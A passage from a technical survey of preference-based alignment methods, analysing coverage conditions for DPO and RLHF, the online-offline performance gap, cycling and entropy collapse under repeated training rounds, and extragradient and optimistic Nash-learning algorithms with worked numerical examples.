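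Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula from earlier work on reward models, d·(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. This curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero when d is e times larger, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. A parabola in d fitted about as well, so the data establish that the win rate rises and then falls, but not that it follows this particular formula.

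These models are small and old, but a check with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on dialogue data showed a similar pattern. Later results are mixed. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, still treat over-optimization as a problem and report that their remedy helps most when regularization is weak. In *CroCo* (2026), however, an early peak did not lead to a decline. Offline DPO on EuroLLM-9B peaked on Danish tasks by step 200, about 0.6 above the baseline, and stayed there.

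A hump could also have other causes, such as too large a step size. The argument that missing data is at fault needs a theory of which gaps matter.

### Three kinds of coverage

Let μ(y | x) be the distribution that produced the answers in the dataset. The largest density ratio of a policy π is

D(π) = max over x and y of π(y | x) / μ(y | x).

This number limits how much an error can grow when one moves from the data to the policy's own answers. If e(x, y) is the error in a learned reward, then

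E_π[e²] = E_μ[(π/μ) · e²] ≤ D(π) · E_μ[e²].

When D(π) = 10,000, the mean squared error can be 0.0001 on the data and as large as 1 on the policy's answers. Coverage conditions differ in which policies they require to have a small ratio.

| What the data cover | Condition | Methods with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| One good policy | D(π*) ≤ C | Methods that are explicitly pessimistic about unfamiliar answers, which are impractical for language models |
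| Policies near the reference | D(π) ≤ C whenever KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ κ | RLHF with a bounded reward model |
| All policies | D(π) ≤ C for every π | Offline DPO and IPO |

Suppose the answers come from the reference policy and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The target policy's ratio is exp(r/β)/Z(x), which is at most e^(1/β), or 22,026 at β = 0.1. Covering all policies requires a far larger bound, because one of them gives probability 1 to the rarest answer. The constant C is then 1 divided by that answer's probability under μ. For a language model C is finite, but it is at least about 10^60, because the 200-token answer mentioned earlier has a probability of about 10^(−60).

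### An uncompared answer takes the probability

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and IPO need the strongest condition in the table. An extension of the first two-answer example shows why. That example has β = 1 and unlimited labels, and its target policy gives A probability 0.75 and B probability 0.25. The extension adds an answer C that appears in no comparison and has probability zero under the reference policy.

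A policy that gives A probability 0.03, B 0.01 and C 0.96 also minimizes the DPO loss exactly, because the odds of A against B are still 3 to 1. Its KL divergence from the reference is infinite, so its reward minus the KL penalty is minus infinity. Unlike in the earlier example from Fisch and colleagues, the best margin here is finite, because the labels are noisy.

Song and colleagues show that the failure can still occur under an even stronger assumption about learning, that the implicit reward must approximately match the true rewards of both A and B, not just the difference between them. If the implicit reward is too low by 0.1 for both, then 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%, of the probability can go to C, which still makes the divergence infinite.

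The divergence is infinite because C has a reference probability of exactly zero. If C had a reference probability of 10^(−9) instead, the policy that gives it 0.96 would have a finite divergence of about 20 nats, but it would still be a very bad policy if C is a bad answer.

RLHF is safer because it computes the KL penalty on answers sampled from the policy being trained. Suppose the reward model's scores span a range of width W. The reference policy has zero penalty, and no other policy can exceed its reward by more than W, so the best policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most W/β. Its density ratio to the reference is at most e^(W/β). At W = 1 and β = 0.1, a reward model that wrongly scores C one point above A and B raises C's probability only from 10^(−9) to about 0.00002.

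If the mean squared reward error on the data is ε, both methods fall short of the target by at most the order of C·√ε, where C is the constant for all policies in DPO and for nearby policies in RLHF. This difference depends on assuming a bound for the reward model but not for DPO's implicit reward. Song and colleagues defend the asymmetry by noting that developers routinely clip or normalize reward scores, and they concede that RLHF with an unbounded reward model would fail likewise. Even RLHF's smaller constant gives little practical assurance. With C = 22,026, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 requires a mean squared reward error of about 2 × 10^(−11). The theorem therefore identifies a failure that RLHF avoids, but it doesn't predict how well either method will perform.

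It also doesn't show that gradient descent would find the bad policy. Song and colleagues trained DPO on a table of 500 answers, comparing only the first 250 with one another, and report that the average probability of the other 250 rose. Plain gradient descent on a table that starts uniform can't produce this result, because it raises one compared score as much as it lowers the other, which keeps the compared answers' total probability from falling below its starting value. The starting policy or some other detail of the setup must have contributed.

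Rafailov and colleagues give a more convincing demonstration, using a model with shared parameters. They trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two paths through a tree. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths that were not in the comparison, though the DPO results varied a lot between repetitions.

### When features fill the gap

Shared parameters can also make up for missing comparisons. Suppose answers A, B and C have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and a reward linear in these features gives them values of 1, 5.5 and 10. Annotators compare only A and B. C differs from B in features exactly as B differs from A, so learning that B's reward is 4.5 higher than A's also shows that C's is 4.5 higher than B's. With β = 4.5 and a uniform reference, DPO's optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, correctly making both compared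 answers less likely than under the reference.

This corrects an example from Song and colleagues, who print the reward with its two coordinates swapped, making C the worst answer instead of the best. Their simulation supports the point they intended. It used 100 answers with 16 features each, and 10,000 comparisons among 50 of those answers. Both DPO and an online reinforcement learning method raised the probability of the best answer, which appeared in no comparison, while the preferred answers became less likely.

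In the previous section's example, by contrast, C's features do not lie on the line through those of A and B, so comparing A and B cannot determine C's reward.

When rewards are linear in features, coverage should therefore compare directions instead of individual answers. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, do this with V(π), the covariance matrix of the features under a policy π. A policy π covers π′ with constant C if the variance under π′ is at most C times the variance under π in every direction. This constant never exceeds the largest density ratio and can be much smaller. Song and colleagues don't subtract the mean from the features, which makes their test too lenient for preference data. Under it, answers A and B from the previous section cover every policy, even though comparing them gives too little information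 about answer C.

### A lower bound for every offline learner

Kim and colleagues also prove a limit on any learner whose labelled pairs all come from the starting model. Let C be the worst coverage constant for a starting model whose parameters lie within distance R of the target's. To estimate d parameters with a total absolute error of ε, the learner needs on the order of

d² · C / ε²

pairs in the worst case. Halving the error takes four times as many pairs. If one instead measures the KL divergence of the learned policy from the target, reaching a small value δ takes on the order of C/δ pairs, once δ is below about 1/d².

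The constant C can be as large as e^R. For a given reward, the distance between the starting model and the target is proportional to 1/β, so weakening the penalty can increase the required number of pairs exponentially.

The proof uses a starting model that gives one answer almost all the probability and every other answer the same tiny probability. The target is one of a large family of nearly uniform policies that differ only slightly. A learner can tell these policies apart only from comparisons that include the rare answers. But almost every pair sampled from the starting model contains the common answer twice, and comparing an answer with itself gives no information about the target.

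With ten answers, R = 10 and β = 0.1, the starting model gives its favourite a probability of 0.9996 and each other answer about 0.000045. Only about one pair in 1,200 contains an answer other than the favourite, and a given rare answer is paired with the favourite about once in 11,000 pairs. The reward gap is 1, so people prefer the rare answer 73% of the time. Estimating its log-odds against the favourite under the target policy to within 1, a factor of 2.7 in probability, takes about 500 of these comparisons, or 5.6 million pairs. Estimating them to within 0.1 takes a hundred times as many pairs.

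Chat models spread their probability over far more answers than this, so the example is extreme for everyday requests. It is less extreme for a hard mathematics problem, where a model may well find the correct solution only once in 20,000 attempts.

The bound depends on the information in the pairs, so it applies to RLHF as well as DPO if the reward model learns from the same pairs and nobody adds labels. The bound does not apply to a learner that gets new labels on an improved model's answers, and Kim and colleagues prove much faster convergence for that case.

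### Do gaps in the data explain the advantage of online methods?

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested this explanation directly and concluded that coverage alone does not explain the gap. They trained policies with 770 million parameters, using the IPO loss for both the online and offline methods. An 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled a fixed set of pairs in place of human judges, and the offline method trained on those pairs. The online method sampled pairs from the current policy, and a smaller preference model trained on the same fixed set labelled them.

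The online method reached a higher peak win rate than the offline method on all four datasets, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence. Its settings were fixed, whereas the offline results pooled many combinations of learning rate, regularization and training length.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* explains why such results are puzzling. Sampling from the current policy can't create new information about what people prefer, and passing the labels through a reward model can only lose information. The lower bound of Kim and colleagues doesn't explain the results, because both methods in this experiment depended on the same original labels.

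Tang and colleagues saved every pair that the online run had generated and used them as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. They then shuffled the pairs, which changes their order but not their coverage. A little shuffling did not worsen the results, but full shuffling made them hardly better than those of ordinary offline training. The exception was Chat Arena, a dataset of side-by-side chatbot comparisons, where the shuffled data came close to the online result.

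This is strong evidence against the idea that offline training fails only because good answers are absent from the data. But it is compatible with the theorem of Song and colleagues. The shuffled data cover the policies the online run passed through, including its good final policy, but offline methods need coverage of all policies and may drift towards one the online run never reached. I don't count this as much of a success for the theorem, because no realistic dataset covers all policies, so the theorem is compatible with almost any offline failure. It also doesn't explain why Chat Arena was different.

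The second test concerned data quality. Tang and colleagues had the final online policy write both answers in every pair, and the large preference model labelled them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the SFT model and ended far below the policy that had written the data, so low quality cannot be the whole explanation. The test does not rule out poor coverage, because the dataset was also narrower. A strong final policy seldom writes the kinds of answers that the SFT model gives at the start of training. Tang and colleagues suspect missing support, and they found that data from a policy close to the starting model did help.

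The quality of the preferred answers may also matter more than the quality of the rejected ones. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that performance changes little when the preferred answers stay fixed and only the quality of the rejected ones varies.

Nguyen and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for the gap, which also suggests why order matters. For small margins, the DPO loss is approximately

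log 2 − (β/2) · E[m] + (β²/8) · E[m²].

The middle term favors a larger margin, and the last term limits it. If both answers in each pair come from the current policy, the gradient of E[m²], with the sampling distribution held fixed, is exactly four times that of KL(π ‖ π_ref), so the last term acts as a KL penalty. If the pairs come from the reference policy, this is true only near the start of training. In a four-answer example, the two gradients pointed in similar directions at large β, but at small β the similarity dropped quickly and could become negative.

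According to Nguyen and colleagues, the squared term then pushes down the answers in the dataset. But a second part of their formula cancels this push when all those answers have lost the same fraction of their probability, so the penalty does not respond to such a loss. The same thing went wrong in the example where C took 96%. Shuffled data have a similar defect, because most pairs come from an earlier or later policy than the one in training.

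The preference model may account for another part of the gap. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, preference models ranked 70–90% of their training pairs correctly, while offline policies of the same size peaked at about 70%. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also finds a gap when offline and iterative DPO start from the same dataset, and suggests that the separate preference model is part of the cause. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show that even with exact optimization, any of RLHF, DPO and online DPO can perform best, depending on what the reward model and the policy can each represent.

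If the advantage comes partly from the preference model, it should disappear when that model is unreliable. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) argues that on-policy sampling closes the coverage gap between DPO and RLHF but doesn't fix errors in the reward model's labels, especially on answers unlike those it learned from. The Danish experiments in *CroCo* fit this account. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and fluctuated more than offline DPO, which had gained 0.6. The paper attributes this to a reward model separate from the policy, which must judge the policy's current answers reliably throughout online training, but only once for offline training, when the dataset is built.

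## The view that repeated rounds are at fault

Online training also differs from offline training in that each policy helps produce the data for the next. On this view, the policies can cycle or collapse to a single answer even if every round has a sound loss, ample data and a perfect optimizer. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study repeated preference training as a dynamical system, a fixed rule that turns each policy into the next. They work mostly with IPO because its optimum has an explicit formula.

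### One round of training

Take one prompt with K possible answers, and let P_ij be the probability that people prefer answer i to answer j. These probabilities need not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Given the current policy π_t, a round sets a reference, chooses a distribution of answers to compare, and computes the exact IPO optimum:

π_ref,t ∝ π_t^α · π_ref^(1−α),

μ_t = λ·π_t + (1−λ)·π_0,

π_(t+1)(i) ∝ π_ref,t(i) · exp(w_t(i)/β).

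Here w_t(i) = Σ_j P_ij·μ_t(j) is answer i's win rate, the probability that it beats an answer drawn from μ_t. With α = 0 the reference stays fixed, and with α = 1 the reference in each round is the previous round's policy. A share λ of the answers comes from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed source π_0. Chen and colleagues use β for the inverse of the KL coefficient, so their β is 1/β here.

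Let ℓ_t be the log-odds of answer i against answer j under π_t, and ℓ_ref the same quantity under the fixed reference. Then

ℓ_(t+1) = α·ℓ_t + (1−α)·ℓ_ref + [w_t(i) − w_t(j)]/β.

The way opponents are sampled affects each answer's win rate and can change which answer ranks first. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. Against opponents drawn uniformly, B wins 66% of its comparisons and A wins 51%, so IPO with a uniform reference ranks B first. If nearly all opponents are A or B, A wins about 50.5% and B 49.5%, so A ranks first. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution always ranks an unbeaten answer first, but that for any given preferences some distribution does. Sampling from the current policy can therefore improve a round by comparing answers mostly with strong rivals.

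### Preferences that form a cycle

Now let A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each with probability 1/2 + a. A population can have such preferences even if every individual is consistent. If three equal groups rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, each of these comparisons has a two-thirds majority.

Let π_ref and π_0 be uniform. Against uniform opponents every answer wins half the time, so a round leaves the uniform policy unchanged. To see whether training returns there after a small disturbance, write π_t = 1/3 + d, where the three entries of d sum to zero. The logarithm of the policy changes by about 3d, which adds 3α·d to the scores through the reference. The sampling distribution changes by λ·d, which adds (λ/β)·Ad, where A is the matrix of entries P_ij − 1/2. Near the uniform policy, a softmax turns a change in the scores into a change one third as large in the probabilities, so

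d_next = α·d + (λ/(3β))·Ad.

The vector Ad is at right angles to d and √3·a times as long. By Pythagoras, a round multiplies the squared length of d by

α² + a²λ²/(3β²).

If this quantity exceeds 1, the policy spirals away from uniform. When α is below 1, a round changes every policy except the uniform one, so the policy cannot settle anywhere else.

If a = 0.3, each winner wins 80% of the time. With λ = 1 and α = 0.5, the expression becomes 0.25 + 0.03/β², which exceeds 1 when β is below 0.2. The table shows the exact rounds at β = 0.1.

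| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.005 | 0.88 | 0.11 |

The favourite changes from A to C, then to B, then back to A, each time moving to the answer that beats the old favourite. A developer who stopped after round 5 would ship a model that nearly always answers A, but after round 8 the model would nearly always answer B. With α = 1, the uniform policy is unstable at every β if λ is positive.

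### When the rounds must converge

Chen and colleagues also prove that the rounds converge to a single policy from any starting point, whatever the preferences, if

α + (λ/(2β))·‖A‖ < 1,

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. In the example ‖A‖ = 0.3·√3 ≈ 0.52, so the theorem requires β above about 0.52. Between 0.2 and 0.52, the uniform policy attracts nearby policies, but the theorem gives no guarantee.

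Much of this gap comes from two worst-case steps in the proof. The first is to assume that a change in scores can change the probabilities by half as much. This is correct for a policy that splits its probability between two answers, but near the uniform policy the factor is one third, which would lower the threshold from 0.52 to 0.35. The second is to add the effects of the reference and of the sampling as though they pointed in the same direction. Near the uniform policy they are at right angles, and combining them with the Pythagorean theorem gives a threshold of 0.2.

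The calculation near the uniform policy can't rule out a large cycle far from it. But at β = 0.25, a policy that starts with probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 moves more than two thirds of the way to uniform in five rounds, so the guarantee is probably conservative here.

The condition is very hard to meet when there are many answers, because ‖A‖ can be of the same order as K, the number of answers. Chen and colleagues' general bound on ‖A‖ is (K − 1)/2. With that bound, the condition would require β above 24.75 for 100 answers, a fixed reference and fully on-policy data.

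A different measure of distance removes K altogether. Let s be the range of log(π/π′) over all answers, meaning its largest value minus its smallest. Two policies at distance s differ in where they put at most s/4 of their probability. Moving that much probability changes the difference between any two win rates by at most s/2. A round therefore multiplies the distance by at most α + λ/(2β), and the rounds converge whenever

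β > λ / (2(1 − α)).

DPO with a fixed reference and β = 0.1 is guaranteed to converge for any preferences and any number of answers if less than 20% of the sampled answers are on-policy.

### Collapse onto the top answer

Consistent preferences can't produce cycles of this kind, but they can lead to entropy collapse. Chen and colleagues call preferences strongly transitive if the answers have an order in which the first of any three beats the third at least as often as it beats the second, and at least as often as the second beats the third. Bradley–Terry preferences qualify. Under a slightly stricter version, Chen and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the top answer alone when α = 1. When α is below 1, they give a lower bound on the top answer's eventual probability:

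1 − 1/(e^q − 1), with q = λδ / (2β(1 − α)).

The constant δ is 1 − λ times the smallest win-rate advantage that any answer has over the next one in the order, with win rates measured against opponents from π_0. For a given δ, the ratio λ/(β(1 − α)) controls how far the policy collapses. The stated bound also requires a reference policy that doesn't favour lower-ranked answers, such as a uniform one.

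The λ in this ratio comes from a slip in the proof, which multiplies the difference in win rates by λ even though the sampling mixture already accounts for it. Without the extra factor the ratio is 1/(β(1 − α)), and λ matters only through the win rates. Two answers show the difference. If A beats B with probability 1/2 + c, the difference between their win rates is c under every sampling distribution, so the log-odds converge to

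ℓ_ref + c / (β(1 − α)),

as if β were smaller by a factor of 1 − α. Mixing in fixed data changes nothing here. For c = 0.25, β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, A ends up with probability 0.92 at α = 0 and 0.993 at α = 0.5. At α = 0.9, B's probability is about 10^(−11), and at α = 1 the log-odds grow by 2.5 in every round.

With more than two answers, on-policy sampling can increase the best answer's lead in win rate over its closest rival while reducing its lead over the worst answer. For example, if three answers have Bradley–Terry rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the best answer's win rate against uniformly sampled opponents exceeds the second's by 0.204 and the third's by 0.408. If opponents are instead sampled from a policy that already writes almost nothing but the best answer, these leads become 0.231 and 0.381.

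### Simulations with human ratings

To test the theory on less artificial preferences, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated 35,331 answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four answers to each of 7,497 prompts. For every pair of answers they picked one of the five attributes at random and set the preference probability to σ of the difference in ratings. This gave 4,924 strongly transitive sets of preferences and 118 cyclic ones, and they left out the rest.

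They then computed 3,000 exact rounds for each set. On the cyclic sets, the oscillations grew on average with α and λ/β, though their size varied widely between prompts. On the transitive sets, raising α or λ/β drove the final entropy towards zero. In those runs λ was fixed at one half, so λ/β changed only through β. When Chen and colleagues varied λ separately, more on-policy data slightly raised the final entropy. This contradicts a collapse ratio proportional to λ but fits the corrected ratio.

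The simulations show that the formulas apply to more than one carefully chosen matrix, but they provide little evidence about how common cycles are. A single attribute always ranks the answers consistently, so cycles arose only because the criterion changed from pair to pair, and even then only 1.6% of the prompts produced a cycle. The patterns also held when estimates from five simulated votes per pair replaced the exact probabilities, although every round used the same noisy estimates. The simulations did not use a language model, so the results do not account for shared parameters or unfinished optimization.

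### What carries over to DPO

DPO has the same two failure modes, and near the uniform policy it cycles more easily than IPO. The logistic function has slope 1/4 at zero, so a small change in win rates produces a change four times as large in DPO's fitted rewards. Chen and colleagues' instability condition becomes

α² + 16a²λ²/(3β²) ≥ 1.

With a = 0.3, λ = 1 and α = 0.5, DPO is unstable at any β up to 0.8, whereas IPO is unstable only up to 0.2. Chen and colleagues also prove convergence for a large enough β, but the constants make their condition impractical. For three answers with α = λ = 0.5 and a uniform π_0, it requires β to be above 144 at least.

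DPO's collapse theorem already contains the ratio 1/(β(1 − α)), which does not include λ. In the simulations with HelpSteer, oscillations again grew with λ and 1/β, while α made little difference. Lowering β reduced the final entropy the most, and raising λ increased it slightly, as before.

Chen and colleagues prove that DPO's optimum is independent of the sampling distribution if and only if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The cycling argument therefore doesn't apply to exact rounds of on-policy DPO with such preferences and a fixed reference, because every round ends at the same policy. An exact round requires a finite optimum, which DPO lacks when some answer never loses.

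### The Nash policy

Research on games suggests that the cycling comes from the size and direction of the updates, and that the feedback loop itself is harmless. When preferences form a cycle, no reward can represent them, so "the policy with the highest reward" has no meaning. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces it with a Nash policy, the solution of

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

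Since both players have the same options, a Nash policy wins at least half the time against every other policy. In the three-answer cycle it is the uniform policy. The regularized version subtracts β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) from the first player's payoff and adds β·KL(π′ ‖ π_ref), so that each player pays for leaving the reference. It has a single solution, which satisfies

π(i) ∝ π_ref(i) · exp(w(i)/β),

where w(i) is answer i's win rate against π itself. This is precisely the policy that a fully on-policy round of IPO with a fixed reference leaves unchanged. Chen and colleagues' rounds therefore have a sensible fixed point and fail only to reach it.

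Smaller steps are the simplest remedy. Let θ be the policy's scores and w the win rates against the current policy. Online mirror descent moves part of the way:

θ_next = (1 − ηβ)·θ + ηβ·θ_ref + η·w.

At η = 1/β, this update is a full IPO round. For smaller η, it is a round with α = 1 − ηβ and a KL coefficient of 1/η, so a reference close to the current policy does not by itself make training unstable. In the example with a = 0.3 and λ = 1, rounds with α = 0.95 and β = 1.5 have the same fixed point as rounds with α = 0.5 and β = 0.15. The disturbance shrinks by about 4% per round with the larger α and β, but the policy cycles with the smaller ones. If the steps are infinitely small, the divergence KL(π* ‖ π) from the Nash policy π* falls at a rate of at least β from any starting point, however strong the cycles are. Ordinary online training takes many small gradient steps, so it may be less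 prone to oscillate than a proof about fully optimized rounds suggests.

The drawback is slow progress when β is small. At β = 0.01 and a = 0.3, mirror descent with the best step size removes only 0.17% of a small disturbance per step.

### Looking ahead before each step

When preferences form a cycle, they push the policy at right angles to its displacement from the Nash policy. A straight step along the tangent of a circle ends outside the circle, so the policy spirals outward. Extragradient methods take a trial step, measure the preferences there, and then move from the original point using that measurement. The push at the trial point is turned slightly inward, which counters the outward drift.

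Without a KL penalty, an ordinary step near the uniform policy multiplies the squared displacement by 1 + b², where b = ηa/√3. This factor always exceeds 1. An extragradient step multiplies the squared displacement by 1 − b² + b⁴, which is below 1 whenever b is below 1. With a = 0.3 and η = 1, a hundred ordinary steps enlarge the displacement by a factor of 4.4, while a hundred extragradient steps shrink it to 23% of its initial size.

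Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, apply this idea to the regularized game. Their update is

θ_trial = (1 − ηβ)·θ + ηβ·θ_ref + η·w(π),

θ_next = (1 − ηβ)·θ + ηβ·θ_ref + η·w(π_trial),

where w(π) stands for the win rates against π. For a table of K answers and η at most 1/(β + 2K + 1), they prove that

E[KL(π* ‖ π_T)] ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T · KL(π* ‖ π_0) + 4σ²·log(3K)/β,

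where π_0 now denotes the initial policy and σ² bounds the noise in the estimated win rates. This is a last-iterate guarantee: it covers the final policy. Many older methods only guarantee that the average of all policies approaches a Nash policy. In the three-answer cycle the average can be nearly uniform while every single policy is lopsided, and a developer would have to store and mix all of them to benefit.

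The table compares the guarantees for a known preference matrix. The permitted duality gap, ε, measures how much an opponent can gain by exploiting the policy. OMWU is an optimistic method described below.

| Method | Regularized Nash policy | Nash policy without the penalty | Covers the final policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online mirror descent | error of order 1/T | about 1/ε² steps | No, only the average |
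| Nash-MD | error of order 1/T | no rate given | Yes |
| EGPO | error of order (1 − ηβ)^T | about 1/ε steps | Yes |
| OMWU | not its target | about log(1/ε) steps after an initial phase | Yes |

Nash-MD, the algorithm in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, takes each mirror-descent step from a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy. Chen and colleagues use the same kind of mixture as their moving reference. So this kind of mixture destabilizes training at one step size but is part of a convergent algorithm at another.

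EGPO's linear rate can be very slow for language models because it depends on the number of possible answers. With 10 answers and β = 0.1, the largest permitted step halves the first term of the bound in about 146 steps. With a million answers, this takes about 14 million steps, and a language model can write far more than a million answers. The bound also includes a noise term. For 10 answers and a uniform starting policy, this term alone can exceed the initial divergence unless each win-rate estimate uses about 15 votes or more.

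*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves last-iterate convergence for self-play policy gradient with general policy parameterizations, not only tabular ones, provided that the regularization is strong enough. A proximal-point scheme removes this requirement by solving a series of subgames with stronger regularization. The practical algorithm, Nash Prox, adds an exponential moving average of the policy for stability and matches the best existing methods in experiments.

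### Optimistic updates without a penalty

An optimistic method gets the benefit of looking ahead with half the preference measurements, because it reuses those from the last trial point to choose the next one. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, analyse optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU), which does this without a KL penalty. After an initial phase that may include oscillations, the final policy converges linearly to a Nash policy of the original game.

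The proof requires a Nash policy that gives every answer nonzero probability. The three-answer cycle has such a policy, but none exists if even one answer loses to all the others. Since most strings of tokens are gibberish, the assumption fails for any realistic prompt. Even where it holds, the guaranteed rate is proportional to the cube of the smallest probability in the Nash policy. With 1,000 answers, this probability is at most 0.001, so its cube is at most 10^(−9).

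Dropping the KL penalty also brings back entropy collapse. If one answer beats every other, the only Nash policy of the original game gives that answer probability 1, so a policy that converges to the Nash policy loses all its entropy. Optimistic and extragradient updates prevent cycling, but only the KL penalty keeps the policy spread over several answers.

### Experiments with last-iterate methods

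On small game matrices, the methods behave much as the theory predicts. In Zhou and colleagues' exact simulations, EGPO's error fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Its advantage was largest at β = 0.01. At larger β, mirror descent did about as well, presumably because the penalty already damped the rotation. OMWU converged linearly on random matrices with 10 answers, and it also did best when a neural network represented a policy over 100 answers. Methods with a penalty stalled at an error that depended on β. Three other methods, which used 10 gradient steps per round to approximately solve an inner optimization problem, failed to converge and took 3 to 10 times as long to run. The OMWU experiments did not include language models because of a lack of computing resources.

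Zhou and colleagues trained a version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters as the policy. Another copy, trained on public preference data, supplied the preferences for both training and evaluation. They implemented EGPO with an online IPO loss, which compares two answers against a third from the current policy or the trial policy. They trained with each method for 10 epochs on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and compared the two best checkpoints from each.

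| Method | Best win rate against the reference model |
|---|---|
| EGPO | 77.4% |
| Nash-MD | 72.9% |
| Online mirror descent | 72.8% |
| Magnetic preference optimization (MPO) | 71.9% |

In direct comparisons, EGPO beat mirror descent 56–58% of the time and beat MPO 51–53% of the time. The lead over mirror descent suggests that looking ahead helps, but the experiment doesn't show that it helped by preventing cycles. MPO beat Nash-MD directly despite a lower win rate against the reference, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign of non-transitive preferences. But both methods beat the reference, so these results don't form a cycle.

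### Preferences that the learner has yet to discover

Most of these convergence proofs start from a known preference matrix, or at least from noisy estimates for every answer. A language model learns only about the answers that it samples. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, show that this can defeat a game-theoretic method even when its updates are sound. They study INPO, which approximates mirror descent by fitting a squared loss to pairs from the current policy, and construct a case in which the reference rarely produces an informative answer. With n pairs per round, the duality gap stays above a constant through round T with probability at least 1 − p whenever

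4n(T + 1) ≤ p·e^(1/(4β)).

For p = 0.05 and β = 0.01, about 900 million pairs may not be enough. At β = 0.1, the condition can't hold for even a single pair, so the result doesn't apply to training at that value.

Their remedy, exploratory Nash preference optimization (ENPO), pairs answers from earlier policies with answers from an explorer, a policy chosen to expose poorly understood comparisons. It also stabilizes the updates by adding a term that rewards the learner for assigning high likelihood to its own recent answers. Nan and colleagues prove that ENPO avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β. A practical variant replaces the explorer with an approximation that requires less computation. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this variant consistently outperformed the RLHF and Nash-learning baselines they tested, using the same amount of computation.

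## Whether sampling from the current model helps or harms

Kim and colleagues prove that on-policy DPO can approach the target policy exponentially fast without special exploration. But on-policy rounds also produce the oscillation and entropy collapse in Chen and colleagues' theorems. These results are compatible because sampling affects only how precisely each round estimates a fixed target in Kim and colleagues' analysis, while it can move the target in Chen and colleagues'.

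### Why each batch can teach more than the last

Kim and colleagues study plain DPO in batches. In each round, the current policy generates two answers to each of n prompts, and annotators choose between them with Bradley–Terry probabilities. The next policy exactly minimizes the DPO loss on that batch alone. The reference is always the starting model, and the policy is log-linear, with parameters confined to a ball of radius R.

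In the earlier example with ten answers, a given rare answer was paired with the favourite in about one in 11,000 pairs sampled from the starting model. Once the policy is close to the nearly uniform target, the same two answers are paired about once in 50. A new round of sampling can therefore yield about 220 times as many of these comparisons for the same number of labels.

To make this precise, let r_k bound the distance between the parameters after k rounds and those of the target policy. Let C(r) be the worst coverage constant of any policy within distance r of the target. With high probability, one round gives the bound

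r_(k+1)² = A · C(r_k) / n.

The factor A depends on β, R, the number of features, and how much the features vary under the target policy. It depends only logarithmically on n. A smaller error improves coverage, which makes the next error smaller. The guaranteed region around the target therefore shrinks each round until C reaches its minimum of 1, when the only remaining error comes from the noise in a batch of n labels.

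Suppose C(r) takes its largest possible value, e^(2r), the starting distance is 4, and n is chosen so that the bound after one round is 1. The table compares this with an offline learner that gets the same number of labels, all on answers from the starting model.

| Batches labelled | Error bound, on-policy | Error bound, offline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.58 |
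| 4 | 0.019 | 0.50 |

The offline learner would need about 2,900 batches to match the bound the on-policy learner reaches after four. But this advantage depends on the batch size. With batches one sixteenth as large, the on-policy bound starts at 4 and never improves.

The theorem generalizes this. If n exceeds a threshold proportional to C(R), the squared error after K rounds is at most the larger of R²ρ^(2K) and a statistical floor of order 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor. Here ρ can be any factor below 1, but a smaller ρ requires a larger batch. The squared error also bounds the KL divergence of the final policy from the target.

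The constants are much too large to guide a real run. With ten answers, R = 10, β = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound applies only once the first batch has almost nine trillion pairs. The theorem shows how the error scales, but it is of little use for deciding how many labels to buy.

### How many labels the rounds save

In the worst case, C(R) is about e^R, or 22,026 at R = 10. If we ignore constants and factors that depend on the number of features, the offline lower bound for an error of ε = 0.1 is C/ε², or 2.2 million pairs. On-policy DPO needs about log(R/ε) rounds, each with a batch of C or R²/ε² pairs, whichever is larger. Here that means about 4.6 rounds of 22,026 pairs, or roughly 100,000 pairs in total.

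At ε = 0.01, the offline requirement rises to 220 million pairs and the on-policy requirement to about 7 million. C increases the number of pairs both methods need in the first batch, because that batch must come from the starting model. For the offline learner, C also increases the number of extra pairs needed for each later gain in accuracy.

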